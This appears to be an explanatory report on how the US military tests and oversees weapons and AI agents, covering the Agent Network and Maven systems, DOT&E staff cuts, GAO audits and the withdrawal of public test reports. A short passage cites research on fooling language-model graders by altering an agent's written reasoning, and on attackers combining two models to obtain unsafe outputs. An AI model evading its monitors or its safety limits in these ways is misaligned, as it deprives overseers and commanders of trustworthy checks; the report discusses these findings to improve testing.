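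Troops also choose when to fly. Crews who learn that the drone performs poorly in fog may stop flying it on foggy days, which would raise their average success rate even though the drone hasn't improved. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) similarly warn in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that troops in the field bypass systems they don't trust. A monitoring plan should therefore have crews log each flight they decide against and the reason.

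### Agents built on language models

A change to the drone's version or camera is easy to spot, but an AI agent can change without either. This kind of agent is a language model with added software that lets it plan a task, call tools such as databases, and keep a memory between sessions.

Richard and colleagues examined whether established test methods still work for AI agents in command and control, which means directing military forces. They screened 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and extracted 240 testing practices. They counted a practice only if the source described what it examines, at which stage and against what criterion. In July and August 2026 they also interviewed a dozen people from operational testing, defence procurement, AI evaluation and military AI policy. They then identified the assumptions each method relies on about the system under test, and found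 eight that agents weaken.

| Assumption | How agents weaken it |
|---|---|
| Testers can divide behaviour into classes | The agent makes up its own plans |
| Testers can specify the inputs | The agent chooses which sources to search |
| The set of connected tools and systems is fixed | It can grow after approval |
| Repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process | Each step shapes the next, and memory carries over |
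| Evidence stays current until a declared change | Memory alters behaviour with no new version |
| The objective stays fixed | The agent reorders priorities as events unfold |
| Tests of the parts predict the whole | Agents send each other free text that no one specified |
| A person can supervise the system | The agent may act too fast, or too opaquely, to follow |

Whenever testers let one case stand for many, they rely on sorting behaviours into classes. Richard and colleagues imagine an agent that proposes two moves. One shifts a maintenance unit between support areas. The other removes the unit screening the main attack, an hour before the attack begins. Both are unit reassignments, so a tester might put them in the same class and try only the harmless one. A separate class for screening units would fix this case, but the agent can combine units and data in so many ways that testers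 cannot list every dangerous plan in advance.

The assumption about repeated trials also fails in a second scenario, where two staffs give a planning agent the same problem and get different plans, though neither staff has made a mistake. The agent may also take much longer on one plan than on the other. Testers can measure this variation by running the agent many times with the same model, tools and starting memory. If 18 of 20 runs produce a workable plan but the runs take from 5 to 50 minutes, a commander who needs a plan within 15 minutes has to know how much run times vary as well as the 90 percent success rate. If the agent keeps its memory between runs, the trials are also correlated.

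An agent's memory can also make test evidence out of date. In another scenario, an agent maintains a picture of the ships at sea and passes it from one watch to the next. The picture mixes sensor observations with the agent's own inferences, without marking which is which. On Monday, the agent infers from one weak radar return that a trawler is a warship. By Thursday, an officer who has never seen that return finds the trawler recorded as a warship. Nobody has updated the software, so nothing triggers a retest, yet the agent no longer behaves as it did in the test. Wiping its memory after every watch would restore the tested state, but it would also remove the continuity that made the agent useful.

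As one remedy, Richard and colleagues discuss keeping a frozen copy of the agent as approved and occasionally giving it a sample of the live inputs. A growing difference between the copy's outputs and the fielded agent's would reveal the effect of accumulated memory, but it would not by itself show which agent was right.

Richard and colleagues think that testers could still support a narrower claim if the methods mature, namely that an agent works in a declared role and set of conditions. Developers of driverless cars already limit their claims to certain weather and types of road. This is harder in war because the enemy influences the conditions.

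Testers can judge the agent's steps as well as its final answer, which would catch a sensible plan built on an unauthorised action. Another language model can do the grading, but such graders are easy to fool. Richard and colleagues cite research in which changing an agent's written reasoning, but not its actions, raised false-positive rates by up to 90 percent.

A separate program can block specified actions before the agent carries them out, such as moving a screening unit without the commander's approval. This seems to support the firmest of the narrower claims, because the block works even when nobody can predict the agent's plan, but it protects only against actions that someone thought to forbid. Finally, testers can report how much results vary between runs as well as the average, as in the planning example.

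Agents that will work as a team need to be tested together. In one experiment that Richard and colleagues cite, two models each complied with less than 3 percent of harmful requests when attacked alone, but an attacker who combined them got unsafe outputs 43 percent of the time. Testing a new agent by itself therefore gives only weak evidence about the safety of the team it will join.

Richard and colleagues want someone to be responsible for the remaining uncertainty, and they want its acceptance to expire under a set condition. An approval might lapse after 90 days, or as soon as the agent gains a new tool, unless a named officer decides to renew it and keep the system in service.

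The study draws on public documents, so classified programmes may already do some of what it finds missing, and the researchers chose interviewees from their own contacts. They inferred the problems from how agents and test methods work, without running experiments, and many of the remedies are untried in command and control. They also leave the assessment of human supervision to later research, although military assurances about agents rely heavily on that supervision. Despite these limits, the argument about memory is convincing, because an agent that consults its earlier conclusions will be influenced by them. Experiments are needed to show how often this leads to a serious error.

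### Agent Network and Maven

The Pentagon is already introducing such agents. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* announced Agent Network in June 2026. The agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds. They are meant for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", according to ai.mil, the website of the Pentagon's AI office. (The kill chain is the steps from finding a target to striking it.) The Department of War says that Agent Network does not select or strike targets autonomously, and promises "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight".

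That promise will be hard to keep. In Washington Technology's *Agentic-AI tools aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026), a defence official from outside the programme says keeping track of how every agent in the department performs is a major challenge. The department also missed its July deadline for first demonstrations of its priority AI projects, including Agent Network. Kane and Chaudhry found no public statement on the projects' status.

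The US military has already used a language model for targeting in war. Maven Smart System is a Palantir platform that merges intelligence and other data for commanders. Kane and Chaudhry report that US Central Command used Anthropic's language model, Claude, through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports a statement by the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, that Maven helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. The number of Maven users grew from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 by September.

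These figures are evidence that people use Maven heavily and that it helps them work fast, but they don't include the share of targets that were valid. A critical operational issue might be whether a targeting staff with Maven can find valid military targets in time, without striking people and places it should spare. The pace alone does not prove that the checks were careless. At a thousand targets a day, or one every 86 seconds, seven people on duty around the clock could give each target ten minutes. An evaluator would need to know how many people checked the targets, how long they took, how often they rejected one, and what each strike actually hit.

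No operational test of Agent Network, or of Maven with Claude, is known to have been published. DOT&E's report for fiscal year 2025 covers a period that ended before Agent Network launched and Epic Fury began, and its lists of Army and department-wide programmes do not include Maven. The lack of a published test is only weak evidence that nobody has run one, because the results may be classified. Public records have also become harder to find. According to the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, DOT&E removed the links to 25 years of its annual reports on July 30, 2026.

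Any test of Maven would also have to keep up with its changes. Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make it a formal programme by the end of fiscal year 2026. That should bring it under the normal acquisition rules, though DoD's AI test manual excludes generative models. Maven's uses are also spreading, and each new task raises a question that a test of targeting would not answer. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the AI chief as saying that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems for analysing data.

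The model inside can change even faster. Kane and Chaudhry report that the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy requires it to adopt leading AI models within 30 days of release, and that in May it raised the number of companies authorised to supply them to its most secret networks from one to eight. Under the 2020 test policy, an agency had to present its test concept at least 180 days before testing a programme under oversight. If planning began on the day a model was released, the model could be in service for five months before the test started, and a newer one might have replaced it by then. To keep up, the test agency would need a test that is ready to run whenever a new model arrives, with trained staff and a stock of scenarios that no vendor has seen.

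## Audits of whether the testing is done

Trained staff and fresh scenarios cost money, so someone outside the test organisations has to check whether those organisations have enough of both. GAO does much of this checking for Congress. Its auditors examine staffing records and policies and interview officials. They can find that nobody independent reviewed the drone's test plan, or that a report to Congress is late. But they don't fly the drone, so neither a clean audit nor a critical one shows whether the troop will report vehicles in time, for example in fog.

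Recent audits have looked closely at DOT&E, the test director's office, because the Pentagon cut most of its staff.

### The 2025 staff cuts

On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to drop work that was redundant or not required by law, and to shrink its civilian workforce. He wrote that an internal review had found such work and that it slowed the delivery of the best systems to troops. He expected to save $300 million a year, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The office had 126 authorised civilian posts, 106 of them filled, and the order left it with 30. The order also ended contractor support within seven days, as Military Times (2026) reports.

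Anonymous sources cited in *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (Albon, 2025) gave another reason for the order. They said it was at least partly triggered by DOT&E's plans to oversee the testing of Golden Dome, a proposed missile shield for the United States. The Pentagon replied, as CNN reported, that the decision had nothing to do with Golden Dome and "everything to do with rooting out redundancies". The sources' account is hard to check, and both motives could have played a part.

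The studies behind the order would help to settle the matter. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, wrote in a letter published in August 2026 that the Pentagon had given no justification for the reorganisation as of May (Senator Warren's office, 2026). They asked for any analysis behind the order or the savings estimate.

GAO gives the number of authorised civilian posts in each part of the office.

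| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The May figures add up to 89, not 126. The other 37 posts may have belonged to two directorates that the reorganisation abolished. According to Military Times, one of them handled policy and emerging technologies, so it would have been a natural place for work on AI. Cyber and space have since recovered much of their staff, but the land warfare group, which would normally review an Army reconnaissance drone, has 5 posts, down from 19.

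### GAO's audit of the test director's office

GAO audited the reorganisation from January to June 2026 and published its report on June 30. The auditors compared staffing data from before and after the order, interviewed officials at DOT&E and elsewhere in the Pentagon, and reviewed documents from the Institute for Defense Analyses. The institute supplied most of the lost contractor support and manages DOT&E's raw test data.

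The number of programmes on the oversight list fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, after four years between 237 and 266. POGO, a watchdog group, counts a fall from 251 to 152. Some programmes had finished testing, some had merged or ended, and DOT&E decided that it no longer needed to oversee others, so the shorter list does not prove neglect. But the staff shrank faster than the list. The office had about 2.1 listed programmes for each authorised civilian post before the cuts and 3.8 in January 2026, even after some posts had returned. This ratio is crude because it includes administrative posts and leaves out military staff and contractors.

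The oversight list now marks the Army's new XM7 rifle programme for live fire testing only, according to Defense-Aerospace's *Pentagon Restructures Testing Office and Oversight List, Prompting Questions Over XM7 Testing*. The Army can still run its own operational tests, but the test director would no longer oversee the kind of test that might have caught the M16's jams.

*Action officers*, the DOT&E staff who follow individual programmes, told GAO that they now had more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They had trouble getting test data for about two months because the order had stopped work on the support contract. The office also lost some of the secure rooms where they handle classified information.

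The action officers reported a particular lack of expertise in electronic warfare. In the invented drone test, jamming cut the share of timely reports over the town from 93 to 38 percent. A reviewer who knows little about jamming might approve a test plan without a jammer, and the troop would then discover the problem only when the enemy used jamming.

The action officers had this kind of risk in mind when they warned of "undocumented operational shortfalls" in fielded weapons. A documented shortfall can be tolerable. If the brigade knows the drone fails under jamming, it can post scouts with binoculars, but it can't plan around a weakness nobody has recorded.

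GAO's staffing figures come from official records and are reliable. The warning is a judgement by people whose office had lost most of its posts, so they have an interest in making it, but they are also best placed to notice what the office no longer checks. GAO did not identify a fielded system with a hidden fault caused by the cuts, which is only mildly reassuring because such a fault would be hard to find.

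The auditors also looked at the *middle tier of acquisition*, a streamlined route for building prototypes and fielding equipment quickly. Congress gave DOT&E $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 to oversee more of these efforts. By February 2026, DOT&E's oversight list included 15 of roughly 110, or about 14 percent. Action officers feared that the armed services could use the route to avoid operational and live fire tests. GAO reports this concern but no case of a service doing so. Some of the other 95 efforts may be prototypes that are not ready for an operational test, and a service's own test agency can test the rest. However, the law doesn't explicitly require DOT&E to oversee these efforts, so the short-staffed office can leave them out without breaking any rule.

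In June, GAO asked Congress to consider whether to write such a requirement into law, whether the director has enough say over staffing, and whether the Pentagon needs its own store of test data. It made no formal recommendations. DOT&E has been studying its workload, but Military Times reports that the office missed a deadline to tell Congress how the reorganisation had affected testing. The report was due within 60 days after the 2026 appropriations law was enacted, and Congress still did not have it in May.

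### The removal of the public test reports

Most of what the public knows about operational tests of particular weapons comes from DOT&E's annual reports. On July 30, 2026, the office took down the links to them and restricted its current oversight list to holders of a Common Access Card, the identity card for military personnel and some civilian staff and contractors. A defence official told Responsible Statecraft that the reports had moved to a secure network for authorised users (*Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?*).

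The old report files were still at their original web addresses on August 17, according to POGO, which has published an archive of links to them. The official did not say whether future reports would be public. Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) treats the change as the end of public reporting. That may prove right, but it depends on whether the public can read the report for fiscal year 2026.

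The Pentagon's reason for withholding the reports is that adversaries could use AI to combine unclassified details into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles". The risk is real. One report might mention that a drone fails under jamming, another document might name the brigades that fly it, and AI makes it easy to search thousands of documents for such matches. But the old reports had been online for years, so any serious adversary has had time to copy them, and removing them now mostly inconveniences people who didn't. The argument is stronger for future reports, although the director can already put sensitive findings in a classified version.

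The law also limits what the Pentagon may withhold. If the director's annual report is classified or controlled, section 139 requires the director to give Congress an unclassified version with no limits on distribution. Another statute requires the Pentagon to post reports to Congress on a public website. POGO concludes that the removal appears to violate federal law, and a general wish for better security seems unlikely to override either requirement.

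The Pentagon also took the reports offline after September 11, 2001. Tom Christie, the test director at the time, described the thinking to the Center for Public Integrity as "why advertise that our weapons don't work", but he favoured putting the reports back online. Journalists could still get paper copies then, according to Babel's *Pentagon closes access to weapons test reports*. Under President Biden, the Pentagon moved to label the reports as controlled information, but dropped the idea after public criticism.

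Journalists, researchers and voters lose the most if the reports are no longer public. In the last report, for example, they could read that the Navy had based an early assessment of its MQ-25 tanker drone on flights by an unrepresentative prototype. Without a public report, they would have to rely on what the Navy or the manufacturer chose to tell them. An analyst at Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, told Military Times that Congress would also have much less information without the reports, but that overstates the loss as long as the director keeps sending them to Congress.

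GAO's own reports can be withheld from the public in the same way. In July 2026 the Pentagon refused to approve the release of GAO's yearly report on the F-35 fighter, saying that all of it was controlled unclassified information. POGO's *The Bunker* (2026) reports that this was the first such refusal in two decades of GAO reports on the aircraft.

### GAO's review of responsible AI

DOT&E follows weapons programmes, whatever technology they contain. The Pentagon has a separate set of principles and offices for AI, called Responsible AI, which GAO reviewed in *Artificial Intelligence*, published on October 14, 2026.

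The Pentagon reported 378 AI *use cases* as of February 2026. A use case is a specific situation in which someone uses AI, so one system can have several. The total can't be compared directly with the 173 programmes on DOT&E's list, and it doesn't show how many AI systems need an operational test.

The Pentagon's AI chief sets the guidance, and the services and agencies carry it out. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, reports that the office responsible for overseeing this work since 2022 had three of its ten authorised posts filled in February. That is one person for every 126 of the 378 use cases. These three people don't have to do the testing themselves, but they can hardly check how well the services and agencies do it.

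GAO recommended that the Pentagon's AI chief define who does what in the forum where officials discuss Responsible AI problems, decide how often the forum meets, and deal with the staff shortage. GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the Pentagon to carry out its earlier AI recommendations.

GAO examined use cases including AI agents and automatic target recognition, which is similar to what the drone's detector does. GAO's main conclusions concern collaboration and staffing. They don't cover whether any of these systems had an adequate operational test or how well any of them performs, such as whether a target recogniser works in fog.

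According to the review, the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy puts speed first but also directs the department to measure how new AI capabilities affect the mission, which is more encouraging for testers. Testers would measure something similar to resolve a critical operational issue. But much depends on who chooses the measures, since a programme office could count the targets its software proposes each day instead of measuring the effect on the mission.

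### Speed and independence

When Hegseth announced a wider overhaul of procurement in November 2025, he said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Troops are also in danger when they lack a useful system, and a test that delays the system prolongs that danger.

The drone illustrates his point. Suppose a troop watching a town reports 50 percent of vehicles in time with binoculars, and 93 percent with the drone and two feeds per operator. If a test delays the drone by three months, the brigade loses 43 timely reports for every 100 vehicles that pass in that time, which is a large loss for the sake of a tidy report.

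But the same test showed that a troop leader who is short of operators will give one person four feeds, and that timely reports then fall to 48 percent. Without the test, the brigade would expect the drone to catch nearly everything, even though it was sometimes no better than binoculars.

Officials also argue that the old system wasted effort. In the introduction to its latest annual report, DOT&E promises to remove duplication, partly by sharing data between contractor, developmental and operational tests. It also plans to overhaul test policy and manuals, which could help testers of generative AI if the AI manual is one of those revised. Carroll Quade, then the acting director, wrote that the office had kept its objectivity and independence throughout.

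Critics reply that independence is the reason the office exists. Dan Grazier of the Stimson Center, a think tank, told Responsible Statecraft that the military personnel who run the tests "ultimately answer to the service", whose leaders want the weapon fielded. Officials who spoke to CNN described DOT&E as the one independent auditor of equipment across all the services, and pointed out that it can't shut a programme down. Apart from its power to approve test plans, its influence depends on having enough experts to find problems and on people reading their reports.

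The critics make the stronger case on the staff cuts, though not on every proposal for faster testing. Sharing data and testing early can save time without weakening the final judgement. It is much less clear how removing the people who make that judgement saves time. GAO found that the reorganisation streamlined some processes, but did not examine whether any weapon reached troops sooner. More contractor data also means more work for evaluators, who have to decide which data to trust. If the Pentagon wants to field the drone immediately while still testing it, it will need independent testers who can start right away.

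In section 904 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, Congress required the Secretary to request enough money for the director to carry out the office's legal duties. Warren and Norcross say the Pentagon is not meeting this requirement. The administration proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds for fiscal year 2027, according to Responsible Statecraft.

The armed services committees of both chambers reported their defence bills for 2027 on June 15, 2026. The Senate's *An original bill to authorize appropriations for fiscal year 2027* (2026) has a section on improving an alternative test pathway for designated programmes. Section 212 of the House of Representatives' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) would require a "sufficient number" of deputy test directors from the Senior Executive Service, the top rank of career officials. The reorganisation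 had abolished these posts, whose holders had roughly the standing of a two-star general in dealings with the services. Restoring them would help DOT&E win arguments with generals. But the section sets no minimum for their staff, so a deputy for land warfare might still have only a handful of people to follow all the Army's programmes.
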